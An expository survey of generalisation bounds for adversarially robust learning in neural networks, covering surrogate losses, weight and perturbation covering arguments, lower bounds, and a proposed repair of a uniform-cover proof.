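The worst input jumps from one side to the other, and it would still jump if the last-layer weights differed by a millionth instead of a tenth. The hidden vectors that reach the last layer are $\sqrt2$ apart even though the first layer is the same. The covering proof needs a fixed matrix of these vectors before it covers the last layer, but under attack the vectors depend on the last layer.

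The peeling proof removes the last layer, which leaves a smaller network evaluated at inputs that the attacker chose against the larger one. For example, an attacker who wanted to lower the second hidden unit, $\rho(x_2)$, would pick some $x_2\le0$. But that unit has a negative weight in the second network, so the attacker picks $x_2=1$ to maximise the unit's output. The term left after peeling is therefore not the adversarial Rademacher complexity of the smaller class, and the recursion stops after one step.

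None of this shows that the complexity is large. The two networks have the same robust margin even though their worst-case inputs are far apart, and later covering arguments handle the true robust loss by comparing two networks at the same perturbed input. The first attempts, in 2018, replaced the maximum with a surrogate loss.

### The tree transformation

A real attacker has to feed one perturbed input to the whole network. Khim and Loh allow a separate perturbation for every path from a first-layer unit to the output. With one hidden layer, first-layer weight vectors $w_j$ and output weights $v_j$, the margin becomes

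$$\sum_j y\,v_j\,\rho\bigl(w_j\cdot x-\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(y\,v_j)\,\|w_j\|_{p^*}\bigr).$$

As in the linear case, each unit's input shifts by the dual norm of its weights, in whichever direction increases the loss. A deeper network of width $m$ has $m^{L-1}$ paths, which form a tree when drawn separately. The direction of the shift depends only on the sign of the product of the weights along a path, so it is enough to pass each unit's lowest and highest values from layer to layer.

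The extra freedom can only lower the margin, so the surrogate loss is never below the robust loss, but it can be well above it. In the first network of the table, the attacker can now set $x_2=1$ for one unit and $x_2=-1$ for another at the same time. The transformed margin is $2-1-1.1=-0.1$, so the input counts as a mistake under the surrogate loss even though no real attack can flip the network's prediction.

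With the maximum gone, peeling works again. Let $a_j$ bound the $\ell_1$ norm of every row of $W_j$, let $a_F$ bound the Frobenius norm of the first layer, and let $a_*$ bound the dual norm of each of its rows. Khim and Loh prove that the transformed class has complexity at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{2(L-1)\log2}+1}{\sqrt n}\;\Bigl(\prod_{j=2}^{L}a_j\Bigr)\bigl(a_FB+a_*\varepsilon\bigr).$$

The attack term grows linearly with $\varepsilon$, and the later layers multiply it and the clean term by the same product. Neither $m$ nor $d$ appears explicitly in the bound, but as with linear classifiers, evenly spread weights can add a factor of $\sqrt m$ to $a_j$ and, under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, $\sqrt d$ to $a_*$. For one hidden layer with all these norms equal to 1, 50,000 examples and inputs of length 27.7 (the rough figure used above for CIFAR-10 images), twice this bound is 0.54, of which the attack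 term contributes 0.0006 when $\varepsilon=8/255$.

For the cross-entropy loss, Khim and Loh also give a version of their bound that adds a penalty to the clean training loss. The penalty is proportional to $\varepsilon$, the product of the weight norms, and the average slope of the loss at the transformed outputs. It shrinks as the transformed network classifies the training data better.

### The semidefinite relaxation

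Yin and colleagues use a different upper bound, which Raghunathan and colleagues introduced for networks with one hidden ReLU layer under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Such an attack changes the output by at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest possible $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient. The gradient is the sum of $v_jw_j$ over the active units, so one could maximise its norm over all on-off patterns of the hidden units, but the number of patterns grows exponentially with the width. The bound relaxes this problem by replacing the on-off variables with a positive semidefinite matrix. The relaxed problem can be solved in polynomial time, and its maximum is at least as large as the original one. In the first network of the table, both maxima are 2.1, so the surrogate margin of $3-2.1=0.9$ is exact.

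The relaxation can be looser than the tree transformation. Its penalty does not depend on $x$, so it includes on-off patterns that no allowed perturbation can produce. If a unit is so far below its threshold that no allowed perturbation can switch it on, the tree transformation correctly leaves its output at zero, but the relaxation can still subtract a nonzero penalty for it.

The proof is easy because the surrogate margin is the clean margin minus a penalty that depends only on the weights and not on $x$, as for linear classifiers. The clean bound of Bartlett and colleagues therefore applies with one extra term, which is $2\varepsilon b_1b_2/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ in the bound on robust test error. Here $b_1$ bounds the sum of the absolute values of all first-layer weights, and $b_2$ bounds the sum over classes of the $\ell_2$ norms of the output weight vectors. Yin and colleagues stress that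 $d$ doesn't appear explicitly, but $b_1$ can depend on it. For $m$ units, each with a weight vector of $\ell_2$ norm 1 spread evenly over the inputs, $b_1$ reaches $m\sqrt d$.

The clean part of their theorem is a much bigger problem than the attack. For a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, with the same pixel values as before, it is at least $1{,}980/\gamma$ times the product of the two spectral norms. No margin can exceed about 78 times that product, so any $\gamma$ small enough to bring the training term below 1 makes the bound at least 25. The theorem is therefore vacuous at this size for every network it covers.

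### What a loss above the robust loss certifies

Xiao and colleagues object that the complexity of a surrogate cannot bound the robust generalisation gap. Mustafa, Lei and Kloft (2022), in *On the generalization analysis of adversarial learning*, likewise warn that an upper bound on the loss need not lead to a meaningful bound for the original loss. They are right about the complexity term, because a surrogate equal to 1 everywhere is an upper bound on any robust error and has zero complexity, but does not limit the gap.

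The whole inequality still says something useful. Write $\hat R$ and $\hat R_n$ for the population and training averages of a surrogate that is never below the robust loss, and $\hat{\mathcal H}$ for its loss class. Applying the uniform bound to the surrogate gives

$$\tilde R(f)\le\hat R(f)\le\hat R_n(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_S(\hat{\mathcal H})+\text{the usual confidence term}.$$

This certifies the robust test error, given the surrogate's training error. Subtracting $\tilde R_n(f)$ from both ends also bounds the robust gap, with an additional term $\hat R_n(f)-\tilde R_n(f)$ that measures how loose the surrogate is on the training set. Any attack on the training data gives a lower bound on $\tilde R_n(f)$, and so an upper bound on this term.

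Ordinary adversarial training does not minimise the surrogate loss, so a network can fit every attacked training image and still have a surrogate training error near 1, which makes the bound vacuous. These bounds are mainly useful for networks trained to make the surrogate loss small.

### A loss below the robust loss

Gao and Wang (2021), in *Theoretical investigation of generalization bounds for adversarial learning of deep neural networks*, replaced the worst perturbation with the one produced by the fast gradient sign method. This attack computes the gradient of the loss once at the clean input and moves every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The perturbed input is one of the allowed inputs, so its loss is at most the robust loss. For the first network in the table, the derivative in $x_2$ is zero at the clean input (software usually sets the derivative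 of the ReLU at 0 to 0). The attack therefore moves only $x_1$ and leaves a margin of 2, while the robust margin is 0.9.

The perturbed input still depends on all the weights, but now through an explicit formula. A covering argument can work if small changes in the weights move that input only slightly. However, the step uses only the direction of the gradient, which a small change in the weights can flip when the gradient is close to zero. Gao and Wang therefore assume that the gradient has size at least some $\kappa>0$ everywhere, and $\kappa$ appears in the denominator of their bound. Xiao and colleagues call this a strong condition that may fail in practice. Good training makes it less plausible, because the gradient of the ramp loss is exactly zero once the margin exceeds $\gamma$, and the gradient of the cross-entropy loss approaches zero as the margin grows.

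According to a comparison in *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks* (Kouni, 2025), the bound grows like $\varepsilon$ times the product of the layers' spectral norms. If the weight matrices also have low rank, the bound no longer depends on depth. This is because a deep network with limited norms and ranks is equivalent to a shallow network composed with a Lipschitz function of few variables, as Gao explains in *Adversarial Learning on Robustness and Generative Models*.

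A theorem of this kind bounds the test error under one particular attack, given the training error under the same attack. *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (Farnia, Zhang and Tse, 2018) had earlier proved margin bounds for three gradient-based attacks, and Yin and colleagues point out that these bounds assume the learner knows the attack algorithm in advance. Error under a fixed attack can be much lower than robust error. When Mądry and colleagues trained a wide network on CIFAR-10 against single gradient-sign steps, it classified about 95% of test images correctly under such steps and essentially none under their iterated attack.

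### The 2025 bound for unfolding networks

Kouni studied overparameterised unfolding networks, which turn each iteration of a reconstruction algorithm into a layer. The network reconstructs an image from a small number of noisy linear measurements. It learns a single matrix, shared by all $L$ layers, which maps the image to a representation where most entries should be near zero. "Overparameterised" here means the matrix has more rows than columns, ten times as many in most of the experiments. For the 1,024-pixel grey images made from CIFAR-10, the tenfold ratio gives $P/n\approx210$.

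The paper calls its central quantity adversarial Rademacher complexity and starts from the maximum over $\ell_2$ perturbations. It then replaces that maximum with a single gradient step of length $\varepsilon$, so the theorem applies to that one attack and not to the robust loss. The paper also assumes that the gradient has size at least $\kappa$, which rules out perfect reconstruction, where the squared error has zero gradient.

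The proof is a form of parameter counting. The logarithm of the covering number at scale $\zeta$ is of order $P\log(1+\Lambda/\zeta)$, where the Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ limits how fast the attacked outputs change with the matrix. This constant grows at most linearly with $\varepsilon$ and exponentially with $L$, but only its logarithm matters, and Kouni arrives at a gap of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{P\,L\,\log(1+\varepsilon)}{n}}.$$

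The slow growth in $\varepsilon$ and $L$ depends on treating the largest output as a constant. Kouni's own bound on the layer outputs grows linearly with $\varepsilon$ and exponentially with $L$, and using it instead would multiply the whole expression by factors that grow in the same way. The simplified rate is also wrong near $\varepsilon=0$, where it implies no generalisation gap without an attack, though the full theorem doesn't have this defect. In the experiments, raising $\varepsilon$ from 0.01 to 1 increased the measured gap of a ten-layer network about sixfold on CIFAR-10 and 27-fold on SVHN, while $\sqrt{\log(1+\varepsilon)}$ rises about eightfold. Kouni considers the trends consistent with the theory and found similar growth under a ten-step attack that the theorem doesn't cover.

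The bound grows with overparameterisation like $\sqrt{P/n}$, which is already about 14.5 here, so the bound is probably vacuous. But as Kouni added rows to the matrix, test error fell both with and without the attack, and the theorem doesn't explain this improvement. The network also had a much lower test error under attack than one with a square orthogonal matrix (0.034 against 0.229 on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon=1$), although the two unfold different algorithms, so the number of rows may not be the reason. Kouni leaves open whether the bound's dependence on overparameterisation is tight.

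## Bounds for deep networks from covers of the weights and of the perturbations

A tiny change in the weights can't change the robust loss by much, even though it can move the worst input from one side of the allowed region to the other. Two groups used this fact to bound the complexity of the true robust loss for networks of any depth. Xiao and colleagues cover the set of weights in their 2026 paper on deep networks, while Mustafa, Lei and Kloft cover the set of perturbations in *On the generalization analysis of adversarial learning* (2022). Each group claims the first such bound. The 2022 paper cites a 2021 manuscript of Xiao and colleagues' work, but the 2026 paper does not cite the 2022 paper.

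### One input for two networks

Take two networks with losses $h_1$ and $h_2$ and robust losses $\tilde h_1$ and $\tilde h_2$. For any example $(x,y)$, Xiao and colleagues show that some allowed input $\bar x$ satisfies

$$|\tilde h_1(x,y)-\tilde h_2(x,y)|\le|h_1(\bar x,y)-h_2(\bar x,y)|.$$

They call $\bar x$ an intermediate adversarial example. If $\tilde h_1\ge\tilde h_2$, let $\bar x$ be the worst input for the first network. The first network's loss there is $\tilde h_1$, and the second network's is at most $\tilde h_2$, because $\tilde h_2$ is its maximum over all allowed inputs. The two losses at $\bar x$ therefore differ by at least $\tilde h_1-\tilde h_2$. If $\tilde h_2$ is larger, the same argument works with the worst input for the second network. The proof needs a worst input to exist, which it does for continuous losses and norm-bounded attacks, but needs no formula for it.

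For example, the two small networks used earlier, with last-layer weights $(1,-1,-1.1)$ and $(1,-1.1,-1)$, have hidden vectors that are $\sqrt2$ apart at their separate worst inputs. At the single input $(2,-1)$, both have the hidden vector $(2,0,1)$, and their margins are 0.9 and 1.0. This difference of 0.1 is a valid upper bound on the difference between their robust margins, which are equal.

Xiao and colleagues introduce the idea with the one-dimensional classifier $f_w(x)=wx$, where $|w|\le M$, and a single input of size $B$. With label $+1$, the robust margin is the smallest value of $wx'$ for $x'$ within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Suppose $x=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. The weight $0.1$ has its worst input at $0.5$, which gives a robust margin of $0.05$, and the weight $-0.1$ has its worst input at $1.5$, which gives $-0.15$. The robust margins differ by $0.2$, while the ordinary margins at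 the common input $\bar x=1.5$ differ by $0.3$.

In general, the difference at $\bar x$ is $|w_1-w_2||\bar x|$, which is at most $|w_1-w_2|(B+\varepsilon)$. A grid of weights that comes within $\zeta/(B+\varepsilon)$ of every allowed $w$ therefore gives a cover of the robust margins at scale $\zeta$. The grid needs about $M(B+\varepsilon)/\zeta$ points, compared with $MB/\zeta$ without an attack.

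### Covering the weights of a deep network

The common input still depends on both networks, so covering each layer's outputs in turn remains impossible. Xiao and colleagues instead cover the weight matrices, because nearby matrices give nearby outputs on every input of limited length.

The network has ReLU units and one output, and the loss is the ramp loss at level $\gamma$. Let $M_j$ bound the Frobenius norm of layer $j$, and let $M=M_1\cdots M_L$. Clean inputs have $\ell_2$ norm at most $B$, and perturbed inputs have $\ell_2$ norm at most $B_\varepsilon=B+D\varepsilon$, where $D=\max(1,d^{1/2-1/p})$ is the same dimension factor as for linear classifiers with $\ell_2$-bounded weights.

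For each layer, choose a finite set of matrices that comes within $\delta_j$ of every allowed $W_j$. Then swap the network's matrices for their nearest neighbours in these sets, one layer at a time, keeping the input fixed at $\bar x$. The vector that reaches layer $j$ has length at most $B_\varepsilon M_1\cdots M_{j-1}$, so the swap changes that layer's output by at most $\delta_j$ times this length. The later layers can magnify the change by at most $M_{j+1}\cdots M_L$. After all $L$ swaps, the robust loss has changed by at most

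$$\frac{MB_\varepsilon}{\gamma}\sum_{j=1}^L\frac{\delta_j}{M_j}.$$

To keep the total below $\zeta$, give each layer an equal share of $\zeta/L$. In a space of $q$ dimensions, $(3M_j/\delta_j)^q$ points are enough to cover a ball of radius $M_j$, and here $q$ is the number of weights in the layer. The cover of the whole network consists of all combinations of these matrices, so the sizes multiply and their logarithms add:

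$$\log\mathcal N(\zeta)\le P\log\frac{3LMB_\varepsilon}{\gamma\zeta}.$$

Dudley's integral then gives the theorem, which also assumes that some network in the class has zero robust loss:

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})\le\frac{24\,MB_\varepsilon}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{P\log(3L)}{n}}.$$

(The printed proof loses a factor of 2 in its last step. Redoing the integral gives 26 instead of 24, which makes no difference to what follows.)

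If $m$ is the width of the widest layer, counting the input as a layer, then $P\le Lm^2$. For $p\le2$ and $\gamma=1$, the bound is therefore of order

$$\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\,m\sqrt{L\log L}\;\prod_jM_j}{\sqrt n}.$$

The factor $B+\varepsilon$ is the length of the longest attacked input, and the product of norms is the most the layers can magnify it. The factor $m\sqrt L$ bounds $\sqrt P$ from above and appears because the proof covers the whole weight space. The factor $\sqrt{\log L}$ comes from dividing the allowed error among $L$ layers, which makes each layer's cover finer.

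An explicit dimension factor appears only when $p>2$. Xiao and colleagues measure the clean inputs in the attack norm and multiply the whole sum $B+\varepsilon$ by $D$, which is $\sqrt d$ under an $\ell_\infty$ attack. Here the clean inputs are measured in $\ell_2$, so only $\varepsilon$ needs the factor. A second version of their theorem limits the $\ell_1$ norm of every row of each matrix instead of the Frobenius norm, which removes the factor for every $p$. As with linear classifiers, the limits $M_j$ may then need to be larger. Both versions still depend on $d$ through $P$, because every unit in the first layer has $d$ weights.

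With several classes, the constant doubles to 48. The number of classes affects $P$ and the norm of the last layer, but it does not appear as a separate factor.

Like simpler parameter-counting bounds, the theorem is vacuous for overparameterised networks with $P\ge n$. No output can exceed $MB_\varepsilon$, so the robust ramp loss is at least $1-MB_\varepsilon/\gamma$ on every example. When $P\ge n$, twice the complexity bound is at least $64MB_\varepsilon/\gamma$, so the bound on robust test error is always above 1. Xiao and colleagues report bounds above $10^9$ for the VGG networks in their experiments. The theorem still shows that the complexity of the true robust loss falls like $1/\sqrt n$ for a fixed architecture of any depth and grows at most linearly with $\varepsilon$.

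### The earlier bounds for one hidden layer

Awasthi and colleagues had already bounded the true robust loss of networks with one hidden layer in 2020. They limit the weight vector of each hidden unit to norm $M_1$ and the $\ell_1$ norm of the output weights to $M_2$. When $M_1$ limits the $\ell_2$ norm, this class contains the same ReLU networks as the Frobenius class with the same product $M_1M_2$, since scaling a unit's incoming weights up and its outgoing weight down leaves the output unchanged. With $m$ hidden units, they bound the complexity of the robust margins by

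$$\frac{M_1M_2B_\varepsilon}{\sqrt n}\left(1+\sqrt{d(m+1)\log(36n)}\right).$$

Their main text prints $\log(36)$, but the proof in the appendix gives $\log(36n)$. Up to the logarithm, the square root is again $\sqrt P$.

The appendix proof of this result doesn't need a formula for the worst attack, although Xiao and colleagues classify the result among methods that do and therefore can't extend to deep networks. The proof compares a network with its nearest neighbour in a cover by evaluating both at the same perturbed input, which is the same idea as the intermediate adversarial example. The 2026 paper turns this step into a general lemma, extends it to any number of layers, and replaces the single-scale cover with Dudley's integral.

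The integral removes the logarithm of $n$, but the constant is larger, so in the two-layer case the new bound is tighter only for enormous samples. Xiao and colleagues call it strictly tighter because the logarithm is gone. With $d=3{,}072$ inputs, 100 hidden units and $n=50{,}000$, the factor multiplying $M_1M_2B_\varepsilon$ is about 9.5 in the 2020 bound and about 80 in the 2026 bound. The 2026 bound becomes smaller only when $\log(36n)$ exceeds about 1,000, so $n$ would need more than 400 digits.

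Awasthi and colleagues also tried to remove $d$ and $m$ from the bound. At the worst input for an example, each hidden unit is on, off or exactly at its threshold. They show that this pattern determines the worst perturbation for any attack norm with $1<p<\infty$, as long as the clean input has norm at least $\varepsilon$. They can then group the training examples by pattern and treat each group almost like a linear problem. This replaces the square root above with $C\sqrt\Pi$, where $\Pi$ is the largest number of patterns that one network produces on the sample, and $C$ is the number of ways the networks in the class can group the examples.

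Under assumptions they don't spell out, they can bound $\Pi$ by $m^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$. This grows very quickly as the radius shrinks, when the bound should instead approach the clean one. They give no comparable bound for $C$, and the theorem excludes $\ell_\infty$ attacks, so the theorem is better read as a research direction than as a usable bound.

### Covering the perturbations instead

Mustafa and colleagues keep the network class unchanged and replace the attacker's infinite set of perturbations with a finite set of shifts. They assume that moving the input by a distance $t$ changes the loss by at most $\Lambda t$, and choose these shifts so that every allowed perturbation lies within $\zeta/(2\Lambda)$ of one of them. They then build an enlarged dataset that contains every training input moved by every shift.

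A cover of the ordinary losses on this dataset at scale $\zeta/2$ gives a cover of the robust losses at scale $\zeta$. Half of the error comes from rounding a perturbation to the nearest shift and the other half from the cover. The cover must measure distance by the largest difference at any point, not the root-mean-square difference, because the attacker may pick any of the shifts. The argument removes the maximum over perturbations, so any clean covering bound in this distance applies, and the method works for linear models, kernel methods and deep networks. *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (2024) uses a similar argument for a regularised form of adversarial training.

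For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the enlarged dataset can contain up to $(6\varepsilon\Lambda/\zeta)^d$ shifts per example. With CIFAR-10 images, $\varepsilon=8/255$, $\Lambda=10$ and $\zeta=0.1$, this is about $10^{3{,}900}$ shifts per image. The method still works because clean covering bounds depend on the size of the dataset only through the square root of its logarithm. In this example, that square root rises from about 3.3 to 95.

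Let $s_j$ bound the spectral norm of layer $j$, and let $a_j$ bound a second, usually larger norm of the same matrix. The complexity bound for deep networks under an $\ell_\infty$ attack is then, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{L\,(B+\sqrt d\,\varepsilon)\,\sqrt d}{\gamma\sqrt n}\;\prod_{j=1}^Ls_j\;\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^L\frac{a_j^2}{s_j^2}}.$$

The $\sqrt d$ next to $\varepsilon$ is the factor $D$ again. The other $\sqrt d$ comes from the logarithm of the number of shifts. Unlike $D$, it remains under an $\ell_2$ attack and also multiplies the clean term. If the radius is small enough that the zero shift suffices, the enlarged dataset is the original one and this second factor disappears.

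For linear classifiers, the extra $\sqrt d$ is an artifact of the proof. Mustafa and colleagues note that their linear bound grows like $d$, while bounds based on the exact formula for the worst attack grow only like $\sqrt d$. They also apply their method to an attacker who distorts an image through a two-by-two matrix, for example by rotating or shearing it. This attacker chooses four numbers, so 4 replaces $d$ in the count of shifts, and $d$ remains only inside logarithms. The factor therefore reflects the dimension of the attack rather than that of the image. They suspect that a network that first projects its input to fewer dimensions should have a correspondingly smaller factor, but they leave this for future work.

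The two methods differ most for wide networks. Covering the weights adds a factor of about $\sqrt P$, whereas covering the perturbations adds a factor of about $\sqrt d$ and leaves explicit dependence on width only inside logarithms. A single hidden unit has $d$ incoming weights, so $d$ never exceeds $P$ and is usually far smaller in an overparameterised network. The perturbation bound also uses spectral norms, which are never larger than Frobenius norms, although $a_j$ can reintroduce some dependence on width.

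Mustafa and colleagues also prove a faster rate for robust interpolation. For a smooth version of the ramp loss and a network with zero robust training loss, the bound falls like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms. The $1/n$ term is roughly the square of the $1/\sqrt n$ term, so it helps only where the ordinary bound is already below 1.

### Which factors are necessary

Yin and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for fixed limits on the weight norms, the complexity of a network's robust margins under $\ell_\infty$ attacks has an unavoidable term of order $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/n}$. The term already appears in very narrow networks, where the first layer has one active unit, $\rho(w\cdot x)$ with $\|w\|_2\le M_1$, and every later layer has a single nonzero weight $M_j$. The output of a ReLU is never negative, so the later layers only rescale it, and the network computes $M_2\cdots M_L\,\rho(w\cdot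 x)$. The full class contains all these networks, so its complexity is at least as large as theirs.

Awasthi and colleagues prove a lower bound for a single ReLU unit that depends on the sample. If half of the labels are negative, applying it to the narrow network gives at least

$$\frac{D\,\varepsilon\,M_1\cdots M_L}{4\sqrt2\,\sqrt n}.$$

Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack this again contains $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/n}$. No choice of inputs removes it, and neither does adding layers.

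Xiao and colleagues prove that, for some activation function and some dataset, the complexity of the robust margins is at least of order

$$\frac{(B+\varepsilon)\prod_jM_j}{\sqrt n}.$$

The activation function is the identity, so the network is linear and the bound follows from the bound for the linear case. The proof gives a stronger result, with the factor $D$ in front, which the theorem omits.

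Any bound on the robust margins in terms of Frobenius norms must therefore contain the $1/\sqrt n$ rate, the product of norms and the length $B+\varepsilon$, with a factor of $\sqrt d$ on the attack term when $p=\infty$. None of these lower bounds contains $m$ or grows with $L$ when the product of norms is fixed. The factor $m\sqrt{L\log L}$ in the weight-cover bound and the extra $\sqrt d$ in the perturbation-cover bound could both come entirely from the proofs.

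As in the linear case, these lower bounds hold for margins and not for losses. For the ramp loss, even the product of norms is avoidable as a leading factor. Since no loss exceeds 1, one can stop Dudley's integral at 1. For $MB_\varepsilon\ge\gamma$, the same cover of the weights then gives

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})\le12\sqrt{\frac Pn\left(1+\log\frac{3LMB_\varepsilon}{\gamma}\right)},$$

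where the norms and the radius appear only inside the logarithm. This is still vacuous when $P\ge n$, but it is far smaller than the published bound when the norms are large.

The width factor is certainly unnecessary at $\varepsilon=0$. There the robust class is the clean class, and the bound of Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir is of order $B\sqrt L\,M/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, with no $m$. A simple argument extends this to small radii. An attack can change the output by at most $D\varepsilon M$, so it raises each loss by at most $D\varepsilon M/\gamma$, and hence

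$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})\le\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal H)+\frac{D\varepsilon M}{\gamma}.$$

When $\varepsilon$ is at most $B/(D\sqrt n)$, the added term is no larger than the clean bound, so the total has no explicit width factor. For CIFAR-10 under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, this condition holds for radii up to about half an intensity level on the 0 to 255 pixel scale.

At the usual radius of 8 steps, the simple bound is much smaller than the weight-cover bound at realistic sample sizes, even though its added term does not shrink as $n$ grows. For the network with 100 hidden units, layer peeling bounds the clean complexity by $0.25M/\gamma$ and the attack adds at most $1.74M/\gamma$, for a total of about $2M/\gamma$. The weight-cover bound is about $2{,}300M/\gamma$ and becomes the smaller of the two only above roughly 90 billion training images. Removing the width factor at larger radii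 while keeping the $1/\sqrt n$ rate requires a different kind of cover, such as the uniform cover that Xiao and colleagues introduced in *Bridging the Gap*.

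## Does the complexity bound grow with width?

The weight-cover bound for deep networks contains the width $m$ because its proof approximates every weight separately. *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao et al., 2024) replaces this factor with a logarithm, but the new bound can still grow with width through the norms of the weight matrices. For ordinary dense matrices, it grows faster than a weight-cover bound.

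### Width in the formula and width in the norms

A bound depends on width explicitly if $m$ appears in the formula, so that the bound grows even when all the norms stay fixed. The dependence is hidden if the formula contains a norm that tends to grow as the layers get wider. The table compares three such norms for $m\times m$ matrices, all scaled to spectral norm 1 so that none of them can lengthen a vector:

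| Matrix | Frobenius norm | Sum of row lengths | Entrywise $\ell_1$ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One nonzero entry | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All entries equal to $1/m$ | 1 | $\sqrt m$ | $m$ |
| Identity | $\sqrt m$ | $m$ | $m$ |
| Dense Gaussian | $\sqrt m/2$ | $m/2$ | $0.4\,m^{1.5}$ |

The row length is the $\ell_2$ norm of one unit's incoming weights, and the entrywise $\ell_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute values of all entries. The last row of the table is approximate. A large matrix of independent Gaussian entries with standard deviation $\tau$ has spectral norm close to $2\tau\sqrt m$, so $\tau$ must be about $1/(2\sqrt m)$ for the spectral norm to be 1. The average absolute entry is about $0.8\tau$.

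The clean bound of Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir, $B\sqrt L\,M/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, does not depend explicitly on the width $m$, but $M$ is a product of Frobenius norms, which can grow with $m$. For three dense Gaussian layers of spectral norm 1, $M$ is about $(\sqrt m/2)^3$, which is about 4 at width 10 and 4,000 at width 1,000.

The spectral bound of Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky has the same problem in its correction factor. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) rewrites that bound with $L\sqrt m$ in front and divides the correction factor by the same amount. This leaves the value unchanged but shows how strongly the norms may depend on width. Dropping the norms and keeping only $BL\sqrt m/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ would be wrong, because doubling all the weights of a ReLU network leaves its predictions the same and multiplies its margins by $2^L$. Repeated doubling would therefore make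 this shortened bound arbitrarily small.

### The 2024 bound

Let $s_j$ limit the spectral norm of layer $j$ and $a_j$ its entrywise $\ell_1$ norm. As before, $B_\varepsilon$ is the length of the longest attacked input and $\gamma$ is the level of the ramp loss. Xiao and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the robust generalisation gap is at most of order

$$\frac{B_\varepsilon\,s_1\cdots s_L}{\gamma\sqrt n}\left(\sum_{j=1}^L\Bigl(\frac{a_j}{s_j}\Bigr)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}$$

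plus the usual confidence term, leaving out logarithms of $n$, $d$ and $m$. The theorem covers the true robust loss, any depth and any set of allowed perturbations. The input dimension also appears only in a logarithm, but under an $\ell_\infty$ attack $B_\varepsilon$ can be as large as $B+\sqrt d\,\varepsilon$, so some dependence on dimension is hidden as well.

This is the bound that Bartlett and colleagues proved for clean data in the first version of their 2017 paper, except that it uses the length of the longest attacked input instead of the root-mean-square length of the clean inputs. The later version of that paper replaces $a_j$ with the sum of row lengths, which is never larger and can be smaller by a factor of $\sqrt m$, but the robust bound does not include this improvement.

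### Maurey's lemma on a small vector

The logarithm comes from Maurey's sparsification lemma, which approximates a vector by the average of a few random draws. For example, $w=(0.6,-0.3,0.1)$ has $\ell_1$ norm 1. Each draw is a unit vector with the sign of the matching entry of $w$, either $(1,0,0)$, $(0,-1,0)$ or $(0,0,1)$, with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Each draw has mean $w$, so the average of $k$ independent draws does too, and its expected squared distance from $w$ is $(1-\|w\|_2^2)/k=0.54/k$.

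For $k=3$ this is 0.18, so at least one outcome must lie within $\sqrt{0.18}\approx 0.42$ of $w$. Drawing the first coordinate twice and the second once gives $(0.67,-0.33,0)$, which is 0.12 from $w$. The random draws serve only to prove that a good average exists. The cover is the set of all averages that three draws could produce. Each draw has six possible signed unit vectors, so the cover has at most $6^3=216$ members. The same cover works for every vector with $\ell_1$ norm at most 1.

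Maurey's lemma approximates a vector with $q$ coordinates and $\ell_1$ norm at most $a$ to accuracy $\delta$ using about $k=a^2/\delta^2$ draws, so the logarithm of the cover's size is at most $k\log(2q)$. A cover that approximates each coordinate separately has a logarithm of order $q\log(a/\delta)$. Maurey's lemma gives a much smaller cover when $q$ is huge and $a/\delta$ is moderate. As $\delta$ shrinks, its cover eventually becomes the larger one, because $k$ grows like $1/\delta^2$ while the logarithm of the coordinate-wise cover's size grows only like $\log(1/\delta)$.

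### One cover element for every input

Xiao and colleagues use what they call a uniform cover, but one step of their proof needs a stronger property than their definition provides. The definition requires that, for every function and every input, some element of the cover is close to the function at that input, and this element can differ between inputs. The proof then compares a network with a cover element at the intermediate adversarial example, the perturbed input at which the two differ by at least as much as their robust losses do. That input depends on the chosen element, so choosing the element to suit the input is circular.

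A small example shows that the circularity can matter. Suppose the attacker can choose between the inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, both with label $+1$. The linear classifier $w=(0.5,0.5)$ has margin 0.5 at both. Let the proposed cover contain $u=(0.5,0)$, which agrees with $w$ at the first input, and $v=(0,0.5)$, which agrees with it at the second. Some element therefore matches $w$ at each input, but the robust margin of $w$ is 0.5 while those of $u$ and $v$ are both 0, because the attacker picks the input where the element has margin 0.

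The following repair is not taken from the paper. It applies Maurey's lemma to the weight matrix itself, treated as one long vector, instead of to the layer's outputs. With $a_j^2/\delta_j^2$ draws, the lemma gives a matrix $\hat W_j$ within Frobenius distance $\delta_j$ of $W_j$. For every vector $v$ that reaches the layer,

$$\|(W_j-\hat W_j)v\|_2\le\delta_j\|v\|_2,$$

so the same $\hat W_j$ works for all inputs, and the attacker's choice no longer matters. The average of the draws might have a spectral norm above $s_j$. If so, replace it by the nearest matrix that satisfies both norm limits. The matrices satisfying them form a convex set that contains $W_j$, so this replacement can't increase the distance to $W_j$.

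As in the weight-cover proof, replacing every $W_j$ by its approximation changes the robust loss by at most

$$\frac{B_\varepsilon\,s_1\cdots s_L}{\gamma}\sum_{j=1}^L\frac{\delta_j}{s_j}.$$

The logarithm of the whole cover's size is at most $\log(2m^2)\sum_ja_j^2/\delta_j^2$. To make this as small as possible while keeping the total change at $\zeta$, set $\delta_j/s_j$ proportional to $(a_j/s_j)^{2/3}$. Apart from rounding the numbers of draws, the result is

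$$\log\mathcal N(\zeta)\le\frac{B_\varepsilon^2\,s_1^2\cdots s_L^2}{\gamma^2\zeta^2}\left(\sum_{j=1}^L\Bigl(\frac{a_j}{s_j}\Bigr)^{2/3}\right)^3\log(2m^2).$$

Dudley's integral takes the square root and adds a logarithm of $n$, which gives the stated theorem. The theorem therefore still holds, with the same count as the clean bound. The 2024 paper omits the squares from its covering formula, but its final bound agrees with the squared version. The proceedings page for Xiao and colleagues' paper shows no correction.

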